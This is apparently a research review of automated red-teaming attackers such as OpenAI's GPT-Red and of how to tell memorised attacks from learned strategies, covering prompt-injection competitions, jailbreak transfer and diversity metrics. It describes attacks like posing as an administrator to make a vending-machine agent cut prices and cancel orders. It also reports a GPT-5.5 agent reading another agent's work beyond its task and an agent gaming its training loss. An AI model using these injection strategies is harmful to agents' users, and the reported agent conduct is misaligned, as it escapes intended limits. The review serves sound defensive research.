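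In self-play, old strategies stop working, so the attacker has to find new ones. In a smaller trial run, the attacker's success against one defender dropped each time the defender learned to resist the current approach, and recovered when the attacker found another. Plain orders to ignore earlier instructions appeared early in training, while more elaborate attacks, such as text that imitates the target's own reasoning, appeared only later.

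An attacker in such a contest could also cycle between strategies, dropping one and returning to it once the defender no longer resists it. Wallace and colleagues checked for this by pairing attackers and defenders from different stages of training. Later attackers did better against almost every version of the defender, including the early ones, so the attacker seems to have kept its old skills while adding new ones.

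### One opponent or many

The OpenAI paper describes four training arrangements, which differ in how many defenders the attacker faced and whether these were learning too.

| Defenders | Learning? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One | No | Success mainly against that defender, less against unseen ones, and more mode collapse |
| One | Yes | Often mode collapse |
| Nine | No | Different attacks for different defenders |
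| Many | Yes | GPT-Red |

The first row is the paper's most direct evidence that success during training can be narrow. An attacker trained without a co-adapting defender became good at beating its own opponent but was worse at beating others. Wallace and colleagues mention this in two sentences and give no figures, so the size of the effect is unknown.

The attacker often collapsed when it faced a single learning defender, but the run with nine fixed defenders did produce variety. The number and variety of defenders may therefore matter more than whether they learn. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would have to compare all four combinations (one or several defenders, learning or fixed) using the same computing power and the same unseen defenders.

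For the nine-defender run, Wallace and colleagues replayed each successful attack on the other eight defenders. The attacks often failed, so the attacker had not settled on a single attack that beat every defender. Some of these failures may be due to chance, and retrying each attack on its original defender would measure how often that happens.

Wallace and colleagues conclude that the attacker had learned to examine each opponent and tailor its attack. But the attacker met the same nine defenders throughout its training, so it may instead have learned to recognise each defender and use one memorised attack against it. Testing the attacker against a tenth defender would distinguish between these explanations. If it did no better than the nine memorised attacks did against that defender, its skill would be closer to memorisation than the replay suggests.

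### GPT-Red in new scenarios

The best-known test of GPT-Red uses a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). In late 2025, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to inject instructions into agents built on 13 leading models. The 41 scenarios covered tool use, coding and controlling a computer through its screen. To succeed, an attack normally had to make the agent take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

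OpenAI rebuilt the competition internally with GPT-5.1 as the target, using scenarios and goals that differed from those in GPT-Red's training. Wallace and colleagues report in the company's announcement that GPT-Red succeeded on 84% of scenarios and human red-teamers on 13%.

The human figure of 13% is probably the average success rate of single attacks, not the share of scenarios in which anybody succeeded. The competition averaged about 500 attempts for each combination of model and scenario. Dziemian and colleagues later compiled 2,679 successful attacks, taking at most nine from each combination, so people must have succeeded on at least 298 of the 533 combinations, or 56%. The 13% could still be the share of scenarios if GPT-5.1 was much harder to break than the other models, but this is less likely. If the figure is an average, OpenAI compared an average competitor's attacks with those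 GPT-Red chose after practising on the target, and the competitors varied widely in skill and effort.

GPT-5.5 is a better comparison because GPT-Red started as GPT-5.5 and was then trained to attack. GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it had to write a single attack without access to the target. It did much better when it could practise on the target first, and GPT-Red did better still, even when both made the same number of practice runs.

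Some of GPT-Red's success in new scenarios therefore comes from searching during the test, which even an untrained attacker can do. In another experiment by Wallace and colleagues, a model with no red-team training tried to make a defender break its instructions. It succeeded more often when it revised one attack in response to the defender's replies than when it used the same number of queries on independent attempts. Training accounts for GPT-Red's lead over GPT-5.5 at equal numbers of practice runs. That lead could come from better strategies, a better way of searching, or phrases from training that work in many settings. Sending GPT-Red's most successful training attacks into the new scenarios, with only the details of the goal changed, would measure how much those phrases contribute.

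The target in this test was less novel than the scenarios. Wallace and colleagues list versions up to GPT-5.2 among their held-out models, so GPT-Red had probably not trained against GPT-5.1. But it had trained against later, more robust models of the same family. When the researchers replayed attacks from training on held-out GPT versions, the attacks worked up to nearly twice as often on the earlier versions.

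In a second test, GPT-Red tried to steal data from Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, running on GPT-5.4 mini, in ten held-out scenarios. GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each made three independent runs and could choose the order of the tasks and carry lessons from one to the next. They progressed at a similar pace on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red went on to succeed at harder ones.

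This pattern fits an attacker that has learned something beyond a few stock attacks, because it would have used those up on the easy tasks. However, the test had only ten tasks and three runs, and the attacker carried lessons between tasks, so one discovery could solve several of them. GPT-Red's training had also included leaking private data as a goal and coding agents as an environment, so the test shows that GPT-Red can handle new examples of a known problem.

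In the most realistic trial, GPT-Red attacked a live agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. Andon Labs, a company that tests how well agents do real jobs, had built the agent. GPT-Red first received a description of the system and a simulation to practise on. By posing as a trusted administrator, it achieved all three of its aims: cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, having the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelling another customer's order. An attack developed in simulation can therefore work on a live product. However, there was no GPT-5.5 run for comparison, so the result is not evidence that the self-play training was needed.

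### What GPT-5.6 learned from the attacks

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which it released in mid-2026. Success here means that the defender resists, so memorisation would appear as a model that recognises the attacks it was trained on and falls for others. Wallace and colleagues tested for this with three kinds of held-out material:

- **Stronger attacks:** they measured how often each attack worked on a defender over several trials, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half.
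- **New datasets:** they kept back one dataset from each broad area of use, such as web search.
- **A new area:** they kept coding agents out of this training altogether.

By the end of training, GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of the attacks on every one of these tests, and 89% on the one where it did best. The attacks were deliberately strong, and scoring errors mean that even a perfect defender might not reach 100%.

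The split by strength tests difficulty more than novelty. A strong attack may be a refined version of a weak one that uses the same strategy, so a defender can pass by learning to resist the weaker version. This test is useful to a developer, since real attackers also refine their work, but it does not show how GPT-5.6 would respond to a strategy that occurs in neither half. Holding out coding agents is a stricter test of new environments, although GPT-Red wrote those attacks too.

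OpenAI also ran GPT-Red against each model since GPT-5.3 in its copy of the injection competition. The success rate fell with every release and was below 4% for GPT-5.6. This is an average over attempts, so it isn't directly comparable with the 84% of scenarios that GPT-Red broke on GPT-5.1. If every attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, 50 attempts would break a scenario 87% of the time. GPT-5.6 had also trained on GPT-Red's attacks, but GPT-Red had not trained against GPT-5.6, so a fairer test would give GPT-Red another round of training.

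Attacks that GPT-Red didn't write show whether the defender has learned to resist more than GPT-Red's usual methods. GPT-5.6 resisted every human attack in the competition dataset, after the researchers discounted one that the judge had scored wrongly. But people wrote those attacks in 2025 for older models, and attackers who could practise on GPT-5.6 might do better. Dziemian and colleagues warn that fixed sets of attacks go out of date quickly, so they plan to repeat the competition.

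For direct injections, which arrive in the chat itself, resistance changed most against attacks that imitate the target's reasoning. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of them and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. Five of the six test sets came from attackers trained by OpenAI, and the sixth came from an online game in which people attacked and defended passwords. Much else changed between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of GPT-Red.

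A smaller experiment gives better evidence of cause. Wallace and colleagues trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: an untrained model, an untrained model that could practise on the defender, and a model learning through self-play. On held-out direct injections, the defender trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and became the most robust. This suggests that the learning attacker exposed weaknesses that the others did not.

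### What outsiders cannot check

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) reports that OpenAI will not release GPT-Red, to stop outsiders from using what it has learned. This is a sensible precaution, but it means the claim of generalisation depends on OpenAI's own description of what was new.

Calling a scenario held-out means little unless someone can compare it with the training scenarios. Other researchers could find the near-copies in AdvBench because the list is public. Nobody outside OpenAI can check GPT-Red's training environments or its ten data-theft tasks for near-copies. Outsiders also can't search its later successful attacks for text from training attacks, swap its attacks between scenarios, or repeat the runs in which attackers collapsed.

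The human attacks raise a similar question. Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating company the attacks on its own models so that it could make those models more robust. OpenAI treats the competition dataset as held-out, but outsiders can't verify that GPT-5.6 wasn't trained on any of it or on close imitations. OpenAI's paper dates the use of GPT-Red's forerunners in training to GPT-5.2, while its announcement dates it to GPT-5.3. The discrepancy matters to anyone who wants to use GPT-5.2 as a baseline without such training.

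Dziemian and colleagues published the competition environment, so anyone with access to GPT-5.6 can use it to try new attacks on that model. They also gave the full set of attacks to the British and American government institutes that test AI models, which could run them independently.

The published results also don't cover most possible uses of this kind of attacker. Every held-out test of GPT-Red that OpenAI describes in detail uses prompt injections. Wallace and colleagues write that GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks, multi-turn attacks and images, and SiliconANGLE describes it as weak at multi-turn attacks and limited with images. SiliconANGLE also quotes Jessica Ji, a security analyst at Georgetown University, who called the results "very promising" but considers human expertise still critical. Since injections and jailbreaks rely on different skills, GPT-Red's success in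 new scenarios is only weak evidence that a trained attacker would do equally well on new kinds of jailbreak.

### Transfer between targets

An attack may work on a model that the attacker wasn't trained against because that model resembles the training target, not because the attacker has learned a general skill. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, studied this without a trained attacker. They ran 33 existing kinds of jailbreak on 313 requests against 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and collected ten replies to each attack prompt. They measured a jailbreak's strength on a model as the average score of its ten replies, and counted the jailbreak as a success if the best reply scored at least half the maximum score.

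To measure how alike two models are, they gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded the models' internal activations. For each prompt, they listed the 100 others that the model represented most similarly. If G and G′ are the sets of all such pairs of neighbours in the two models, the similarity is

|G ∩ G′| / |G ∪ G′|

which is 1 if the models agree on every neighbour and 0 if they agree on none. Since the prompts were harmless, the measure does not depend directly on how the models refuse.

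Angell and colleagues then asked how well a jailbreak's strength on one model predicted its success on another. No pair of very similar models showed poor transfer. Some dissimilar pairs also showed good transfer, but similarity and transfer were more strongly correlated among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

This correlation could have other causes, such as similar safety training within a family, so Angell and colleagues made models more alike. They trained one model to imitate another's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, and mixed in the imitating model's own refusals so that it would keep refusing. In one pair from different families, the similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. Jailbreaks that were strong on the imitating model then worked better on the model it had imitated, as did new strings that the researchers optimised on the imitating model with GCG. The imitated model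 and the attack method had not changed, so the gain came from the greater similarity between the two models.

How well a jailbreak transfers also depends on the kind of attack. A later version of the paper, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, presented at ICLR in 2026, reports that persona-based jailbreaks transfer far more often than those that put the request in a cipher. Its explanation is that attacks in natural language exploit representations that models share, while ciphers depend on the quirks of one model. The target's ability may also matter, because a model that cannot read the cipher cannot answer the request. GCG's near-random strings also transfer poorly, as the tests between the two sizes of Llama 2 showed.

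The simplest reason for two models to be alike is that they come from the same original model. *One Leak Away* (2025) trained simple classifiers on an original model's activations to predict which jailbreaks would also work on versions fine-tuned from it. For fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B Chat, the predictions were right at least about 75% of the time, even for a version not used to train the classifiers.

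In the injection competition, Dziemian and colleagues found strategies that worked across 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models. They caution that competitors could see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next, which may make transfer look more common than it is. They also collected 95 attacks that worked on the open model Qwen but on none of the closed models.

The judge can also distort measurements of transfer. Angell and colleagues found that counting any reply without a refusal as a success greatly overstates transfer.

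This matters for GPT-Red because OpenAI's paper names only GPT models as defenders. Successive versions from one company probably share much of their training data and methods, so attacking an unseen version is an easier test than attacking another developer's model. It would also help to send each new target three sets of attacks: old ones replayed unchanged, new ones written without access to the target, and new ones written after practising on it. If the old attacks did as well as either new set, their success would come from the stored texts and the similarity between targets. If only practice made a difference, the attacker's skill would lie in searching, and a developer would need to give it access to every new model it was meant to test.

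## Looking for copied examples and removing them

An attack may succeed on a new request or target because the attacker has memorised a training example that also works there. A developer with the training data can test for this directly by comparing successful attack prompts with the training examples, or by removing the examples the attacker may have copied and retraining it. Only retraining shows whether the attacker can succeed without them.

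### Comparing attacks with the training data

The simplest check for copying is to look for exact matches with the training data. Liao and Sun compared the output of AmpleGCG, their generator of near-random strings, with the strings that GCG had tried while searching on the test requests, and found no overlap. But they had trained AmpleGCG on a separate set of 58,111 pairs of requests and strings. Their check therefore shows that AmpleGCG finds strings a direct search misses, but not whether it copies its training examples.

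An overlap would have been surprising anyway, because GCG's strings are 20 tokens long and Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which allows about 10^90 different strings. Exact matching also misses near-copies. The strings that GCG tries within one step differ by only a token or so, and a generator that changed one token of a training string would be counted as producing a new string. Kumar and colleagues did check the next version against its real training data and found copies, but some of the strings they counted as new may have been near-copies.

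Counting shared word sequences catches more copied examples. "What tools do I need to cut down a stop sign?" contains seven sequences of five words, and the same question about a street sign shares five of them. This works well on an attacker that pastes new requests into an old text, because long stretches of the old text stay the same. Like other measures of word overlap, it misses paraphrases.

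Edit similarity allows for small changes throughout a text. It equals 1 − d/L, where d is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other and L is the length of the longer text. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared it with embedding similarity in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, using OLMo 2, whose training data is public. They had the model generate text freely and found the nearest training example for each output. One output repeated a maths question and its worked solution from the training data but changed the wrong answer choices. Its edit similarity to the original was 0.70, below the usual cut-off of 0.9, while its embedding similarity was 0.99. They estimate that string matching undercounts this kind of copying at least tenfold.

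Embedding similarity scores are hard to interpret without a baseline, such as the scores of attack prompts written by the untrained attacker. Barbero and colleagues chose their cut-off of 0.95 by reading examples, and the average output already scored 0.89 against its nearest training example, so a score of 0.9 is weak evidence of copying. The scores also depend on both a prompt's subject and its strategy. Two attacks about stop signs can look alike although they work differently, and a copied attack can look new because its subject has changed to a park bench. Replacing the request with a neutral placeholder before comparing prompts reduces both errors.

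### How much a model has stored

Even an exact match with the training data may not be a copy. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) point out in *How much do language models memorize?* that people can get a language model to produce almost any text, and that a model can add two numbers correctly without having seen that sum before. Similarly, an attacker may open a story with words that occur in its training data because many stories open that way.

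Morris and colleagues measure memorisation by compression instead. The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits it takes to encode the text with the model's help. If the trained model gives training example x the probability p(x), and a reference model gives it q(x), the trained model has memorised

log₂ [p(x) / q(x)] bits

or none if the result is negative. Suppose a training attack takes 300 bits to encode with a reference attacker that never saw it, and 40 bits with the trained attacker. The trained attacker has stored about 260 bits about that particular attack. A stock opening takes few bits with either model and adds almost nothing to the total. For an attacker, a good reference would be the same base model trained on different attacks. The method needs access to the attacker's probabilities, and it measures what the attacker has stored, whether or not its successes depend on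 it.

In the same paper, Morris and colleagues estimate how much a model can memorise. They trained small models on random strings, which contain no pattern to learn, and found that the models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. When trained on ordinary text, models memorised individual examples until they reached this capacity, then began to rely more on general patterns.

Attack datasets are tiny by this standard. Each of AmpleGCG's strings contains at most 300 bits, so all 58,111 contain at most about 17 million. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold over a thousand times as much. This estimate is rough. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the random-string experiment on its own family of models and measured only about 0.8 bits per parameter, and a pretrained model has already used much of its capacity on other things. Even at 0.8 bits,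 the model could still hold about 300 times the training set. Lack of space is therefore unlikely to force an attacker model of this size to generalise. It might still generalise if a general pattern is easier to learn than thousands of separate strings.

### Retraining without the suspected examples

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues give a definition that ties memorisation to cause and effect. In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021), which builds on earlier work by Feldman on classifiers, the memorisation of a training example x is

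mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x) | x in S] − E[M(A(S), x) | x not in S]

Here S is a random subset of the training data, A(S) is the model trained on S, and M is that model's performance on x. The formula takes the average performance of models trained with x and subtracts the average performance of models trained without it.

Measuring the effect of x requires many training runs with and without it, because any two runs differ by chance. Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small language models on each of three collections of text, giving each model a random quarter of the documents. Each document was in the training data of about 100 models and missing from the other 300, so the same 400 models could be used to score every document in a collection. M was the share of tokens that the model predicted correctly. A news item printed in capital letters scored 0.65, which means that models trained on it got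 65 percentage points more of its tokens right than models that were not. An article about stock options scored 0.04, because the collection contained many others that differed only in the company and the prices.

That low score can mislead anyone testing an attacker. If 60 training attacks are nearly the same, removing one leaves 59 to copy from, and the result will look as if the attacker had memorised nothing. Zhang and colleagues found that, among articles with near-copies, those with more copies tended to score lower. An experimenter should therefore remove the whole cluster of similar attacks.

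The measure of performance also has to change. For an attacker, what matters is success on new requests and not how well it predicts the removed text. Zhang and colleagues call the effect of a training example on a different example its influence, and calculate it with the same formula. Applied to a cluster C, it becomes

influence of C = ASR with C in training − ASR with C removed

averaged over several training runs. In the following invented example, a developer has 1,000 training attacks, including a cluster of 60 that all make the same claim of authority in nearly the same words. The developer trains five attackers on each version of the data and tests them on the same held-out requests.

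| Training data | Average ASR on held-out requests (invented) |
|---|---|
| All 1,000 attacks | 70% |
| One attack from the cluster removed | 70% |
| 60 attacks from outside the cluster removed | 68% |
| The whole cluster removed | 45% |

Removing the cluster causes a 25-point drop. About two of those points come from having less data, and the other 23 or so depend on what was in the cluster. Removing a single attack from the cluster does not show this effect.

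The 23 points could still reflect learning. If those 60 attacks were the only ones that used a claim of authority, removing them would also prevent an attacker from learning the strategy and applying it in new words. The developer should therefore read the successful prompts from the attackers trained on all 1,000. If these closely match the cluster, the attackers were probably copying. If they make the same claim in new words suited to each request, the attackers learned a strategy from a few examples.

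Two clusters can also overlap so much in effect that performance collapses only when both are removed. Leaving out a random half of the clusters in each training run, as Zhang and colleagues did with documents, would reveal such pairs and make it possible to estimate every cluster's influence from the same runs. This might take several dozen runs, which is realistic for a generator like AmpleGCG, which Liao and Sun fine-tuned on four graphics processors, but not for GPT-Red, whose training took far more computing power. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) starts from the same definition and aims for a measure that needs less computing power.

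Removing examples is also difficult when attackers are trained by reinforcement learning, because they write their own training attacks and there is no fixed list to remove from. An experimenter could instead withhold the reward from any attack that resembles the cluster and see whether the attacker finds another way to succeed.

Li and colleagues replaced the human-written prompts in the first stage of training their investigator agents, and success did not fall. This was a coarse removal test.

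### Copying under supervised and reinforcement training

AmpleGCG was trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The attacker models from NVIDIA and OpenAI were trained by reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards outputs that succeed. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) would suggest that AmpleGCG is more likely than the other two to copy its training examples.

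Chu and colleagues gave a model two tasks. In a card game, it had to combine the values of four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned to give directions by compass point, then had to use left and right in the test. Each prompt stated the rule that applied. The table gives success under the new rule, counted per step for navigation.

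| Task | Before further training | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The paper defines memorisation as producing near-exact copies of training examples, but these results measure failure under a new rule, which could have causes other than memorisation. The RL models had also had some SFT first, to stabilise the format of their answers.

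Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, trained a Qwen model to solve Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, with moves called up, down, left and right. The model solved 98% of new puzzles, but none when the prompt renamed the moves 1, 2, 3 and 4. Lin and colleagues then kept the numbered prompt but changed the checker to accept only the old words, and the score rose to 93%. The model could still solve the puzzles but was ignoring the move names in the prompt, which had never varied in training.

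When Lin and colleagues trained the model with different names for the moves in every example, it solved between 84% and 92% of puzzles under three unseen naming schemes, and none with the outdated checker. Their RL model solved between 55% and 76%. Varied names did not help with larger puzzles, which required worked reasoning in the training examples. That reasoning came from a model trained with RL, so the result for larger puzzles cannot be credited to SFT alone. The example answers for renamed moves came from an ordinary search program, so that result can be.

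An experimenter could easily adapt the outdated checker to attackers by giving an attacker the question about the park bench, but judging whether the target's reply answers the nearest training request, the one about the stop sign. An attacker that copies whole examples would succeed on the stop sign request and fail on the park bench question.

Researchers still disagree about why SFT often generalises worse. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, attribute this to the training objective, and report better results after weighting each token by the probability the model already gives it. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) attributes the gap to the training data and tries to close it by filtering that data. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found that how well SFT generalises depends on how long training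 lasts, how good the examples are and how capable the model is. When they trained models on worked maths solutions, scores on other subjects often fell at first and later rose above their starting point, so a study that stopped training early would have reported a failure to generalise.

In one of their comparisons, models trained for the same number of steps scored 59.9% on a set of graduate-level science questions after eight passes over 2,500 examples, and 46.8% after one pass over 20,000. Zhang and colleagues found that memorisation grows with the number of passes. A model can therefore memorise more and generalise better at the same time, so evidence of copying in an attacker does not rule out that it has also learned a strategy.

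RL does not prevent copying either. When Barbero and colleagues prompted Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained by RL on maths problems, with only the opening of its usual template, it reproduced some of its training questions word for word. The probability of the model generating some questions rose from about 10^−11 before RL to 10^−5 after, although the training rewards answers, not recalling questions.

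None of these experiments involved attackers, and copying is more likely to work for an attacker. A copied sum usually fails because it has to be correct for the cards dealt, but a copied jailbreak often works on the next request, as the fixed strings did. When it does, RL will reward the copy as readily as an original attack.

### What the base model may already know

An attack that appears nowhere in the attacker's fine-tuning data may still be copied from its pretraining data. Attackers that write readable text start from language models trained on much of the public web, including jailbreaks that people shared and papers that describe them. Comparing attacks with the fine-tuning data cannot detect this contamination, and neither can removing clusters from that data.

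The untrained-attacker control detects some of this copying, because any skill that Padmakumar and colleagues' model showed before RL must have come from the base model. But RL can also turn a published jailbreak that the base model would write once in a thousand tries into the attacker's usual output. The gain would look like something learned during RL, although RL only made an existing output more frequent. Barbero and colleagues saw a related effect in OLMo 2, which was much more likely to reproduce a fine-tuning example if similar text had occurred earlier in its training.

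Release dates can sometimes rule out a base model's original training data as the source of copied examples. AmpleGCG's base model, Llama-2-7B, came out in July 2023, shortly before the paper that introduced GCG, so its original training data cannot have included GCG's published strings. Anything AmpleGCG learned about them came from fine-tuning. Release dates cannot rule out this source for GPT-Red or NVIDIA's attacker, whose base models came out long after people began sharing readable jailbreaks.

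For such attackers, an experimenter could pick a strategy first published after the base model's training cutoff and test whether the attacker finds it unaided. Success would be good evidence of discovery, provided that the attacker had no web access and nobody had circulated the strategy earlier. Failure would show little, since there may be many other strategies to find. The test suits technical tricks better than social ones such as false claims of authority, which are far older than language models and which an attacker could have learned from accounts of ordinary fraud.

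Another option is to build the attacker on a model with public training data, such as OLMo 2. An experimenter could then search all of its training data (over 22 terabytes for the main stage alone) for text resembling each successful attack. OLMo 2 is weaker than the models that companies use for red teaming, so it might find fewer attacks.

### Taking away a written library

Removal is much easier when an attacker stores its experience in a file, because it requires no retraining. AutoDAN-Turbo, for example, searches its strategy library for matching entries and adds those that improved the score most to the prompt of the model that writes the next attack. If the library is empty, the same model writes attacks without any stored strategies.

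Liu and colleagues report that the library kept a high ASR when they moved it to other targets and other sets of requests. Adding seven strategies from academic papers raised the ASR slightly on GPT-4-1106-turbo, a version of GPT-4 from late 2023, from 88.5% to 93.4%, though it was already near the maximum.

Success after a move does not show that the agent has understood its strategies, because every entry includes a complete attack prompt that the model could copy, changing only the request. Deleting these examples while keeping the names and definitions would show whether the model needs them. If the ASR stayed high, the model would be working from the described strategy, and if it fell to the level of an empty library, the model would have been relying on the examples. Supplying random entries instead of the best matches would show whether choosing the right strategy matters. The library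 should stay frozen during every test, as it did in Mao and colleagues' experiment, or the agent will refill it from the test cases.

*Claudini* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers removed most of a library. Its agents write search algorithms similar to GCG, which produce near-random strings, rather than writing attack prompts themselves. The agents normally start with a library of 33 earlier methods and their results, but in the reduced condition they received only GCG. The researchers measured the loss, which falls as the target becomes more likely to produce a required output. The required outputs were random tokens, so an algorithm could not succeed by exploiting their meaning.

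| What the agent started with | Best loss, Claude Opus 4.6 | Best loss, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All 33 earlier methods | 0.12 | 1.06 |
| GCG only | 2.12 | 6.03 |

Both agents did much worse without the library. Opus 4.6, starting from GCG alone, still beat the strongest earlier method with its standard settings, which had a loss of 3.78 (1.70 after automatic tuning). GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted GCG's settings and made little progress. These are losses on the training targets, not success rates, so they do not show how many more attacks would have failed.

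The removal was also incomplete. Both agents could still use the internet, and Opus 4.6 found one of the missing methods there. The GPT-5.5 agent noticed that a Claude agent was using the same processors, read its current solutions and tried to build on them. The researchers then rewound the run. The agents' base models were probably also trained on papers about several of the 33 methods. The effect of removing all earlier knowledge could therefore be larger than the table shows.

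With the full library, most of the progress came from recombining earlier methods, and the results carried over to new cases. In a separate experiment, Opus 4.6 developed algorithms using a single harmful request. The best one succeeded on 80% of 40 held-out requests, compared with 48% for the best earlier method. Since the algorithm searches for a new string each time, this gain cannot come from copied strings.

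Late in one of these runs, however, the agent stopped finding real improvements and began each search from the best string it had found so far. This sharply reduced the loss on the training request but did not help on the held-out requests.

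## Counting strategies instead of wordings

An attacker can reuse a strategy without repeating any text, so comparing its attack prompts with the training data will not reveal the reuse. Such reuse isn't copying, and the developer may even have hoped for it. But an attacker with one strategy tests only one weakness, however many different-looking prompts it writes. To judge what an attacker has learned, a developer has to count its strategies, which the usual measures of variety don't do.

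### How attackers satisfy diversity scores

Researchers usually measure variety by comparing texts. BLEU, a machine translation score, rises as two texts share more short word sequences. Embedding similarity reflects a text's topic as well as its strategy. Token entropy measures how unpredictably an attacker chooses each token. An attacker can change all three scores without changing its strategy.

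The clearest evidence comes from *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), which used reinforcement learning to train an attacker, RL-Hammer, to write prompt injections. RL-Hammer started as an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and learned from 310 cases, earning a reward when the target model carried out the injected instruction with the right details. On 100 held-out cases, apparently with one try per case, its attack success rate against GPT-4o was 98%, compared with 0% for the untrained model.

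The trained attacker often settled on a single pattern for every goal. In one example, it left the goal unchanged and only added sentences before and after it. Wen and colleagues note that one could then discard the attacker and use the sentences as a fixed template. Separate training runs settled on different patterns, so several runs can find more strategies than a single run. The patterns also suited particular targets. An attacker trained against Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded in 83% of cases against that model and 2% against GPT-4o.

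Wen and colleagues then added a reward for variety, using a different score each time. In the table, lower similarity means more variety, and the judge is GPT-4o-mini.

| Reward for variety | BLEU | Embedding similarity | Similarity according to the judge | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 100% |
| BLEU | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 100% |
| Embedding | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 99% |
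| Judge | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 98% |
| BLEU and embedding | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 97% |

Every attacker improved the score it was trained on, with almost no loss in attack success. But when Wen and colleagues read the attacks, they repeatedly found the same underlying strategy. The attacker rewarded on BLEU had varied its capitalisation and swapped words, while the one rewarded on embeddings had put an irrelevant question in front of the same core text.

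The BLEU attacker's embedding similarity rose from 0.65 to 0.72, so the two scores conflict on whether its attacks became more varied. The judge's ratings are more worrying for later work, because it rated the attacks with irrelevant questions as almost completely dissimilar. Asking a language model whether two attacks differ therefore does not by itself solve the problem.

### Why entropy does not count strategies

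Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, used token entropy to stop their attacker from narrowing too soon. Against a strong defence, almost every early attack fails. Training then reinforces whatever the few successes have in common, the attacker's output becomes repetitive, and it stops exploring before it has found anything that works widely. Yin and colleagues therefore added a bonus for unpredictable output, with the weight

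β = β_base + (β_max − β_base) · (τ − r) / τ when r < τ, and β = β_base otherwise

where r is the current average reward, which here equals the share of attacks that succeed, and τ is a threshold. The bonus applies only while entropy is below a cap, because too much randomness produces nonsense. A second change gives rare successes more influence on the attacker's weights.

Yin and colleagues trained PISmith on 100 examples from one question-answering dataset, against a model that its developers had trained to resist injections. Across 13 datasets, 12 of them not used in training, PISmith succeeded on 87% of single tries, compared with 48% for RL-Hammer and 5% for the same learning algorithm without the two changes. Removing only the entropy bonus lowered PISmith's rate to 9%.

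So entropy helped the attacker find a strategy, but the formula does little to encourage a search for a second one, because the bonus drops to its base level once the success rate passes τ. The results on the 12 new datasets don't show that the attacker found several strategies either, since one text that suits this target could work on all of them.

An invented example shows how badly entropy can rank two attackers. The first always makes the same claim of authority in 20 words, choosing each word at random from four synonyms. It can write about a trillion different texts, and its entropy is 2 bits per word. The second has eight fixed 20-word texts, each using a different strategy, and picks one at random. Its entropy is 3 bits for the whole text, or 0.15 bits per word. By this measure, the attacker with eight strategies looks more than ten times as repetitive as the attacker with one.

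### From attack prompts to a dictionary of strategies

A better measure would ignore wording and topic and compare how attacks work. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, built one for prompt injections. They adapted it from a study of jailbreaks, *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (2026), by Dabas and colleagues. The procedure has five steps:

1. A language model reads each successful attack prompt and writes one or more records. Each record names a strategy, quotes the passage that carries it, and explains how the passage works without mentioning the topic.
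2. An embedding model turns each explanation into a vector of length 1.
3. An algorithm called sparse dictionary learning finds a small set of vectors, or components, from which it can approximately rebuild all the explanations.
4. For each component, the software finds the original records that best match it, and a language model uses them to write a name and description. The software then merges components whose descriptions are nearly the same.
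5. To score a new attack, the software finds the components that best rebuild its explanations. A language model then grades how fully those components account for the attack.

The third step solves

min ½‖X − DΓ‖² + α‖Γ‖₁

over D and Γ. The symbols mean:

- **X** is a table of numbers with one column for each explanation.
- **D** is the dictionary, with one column for each component. He and colleagues used 32 components.
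- **Γ** holds the weights. Each of its columns says how much of every component goes into one explanation, so DΓ is the rebuilt version of X.
- **‖X − DΓ‖²** is the rebuilding error, the sum of the squared differences between the two tables.
- **‖Γ‖₁** is the sum of the sizes of all the weights, ignoring their signs.
- **α** sets the price of using weights. A higher α makes the algorithm rebuild each explanation from fewer components.

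No column of D may be longer than 1. Without this limit, the algorithm could avoid the penalty by making the components very large and the weights very small.

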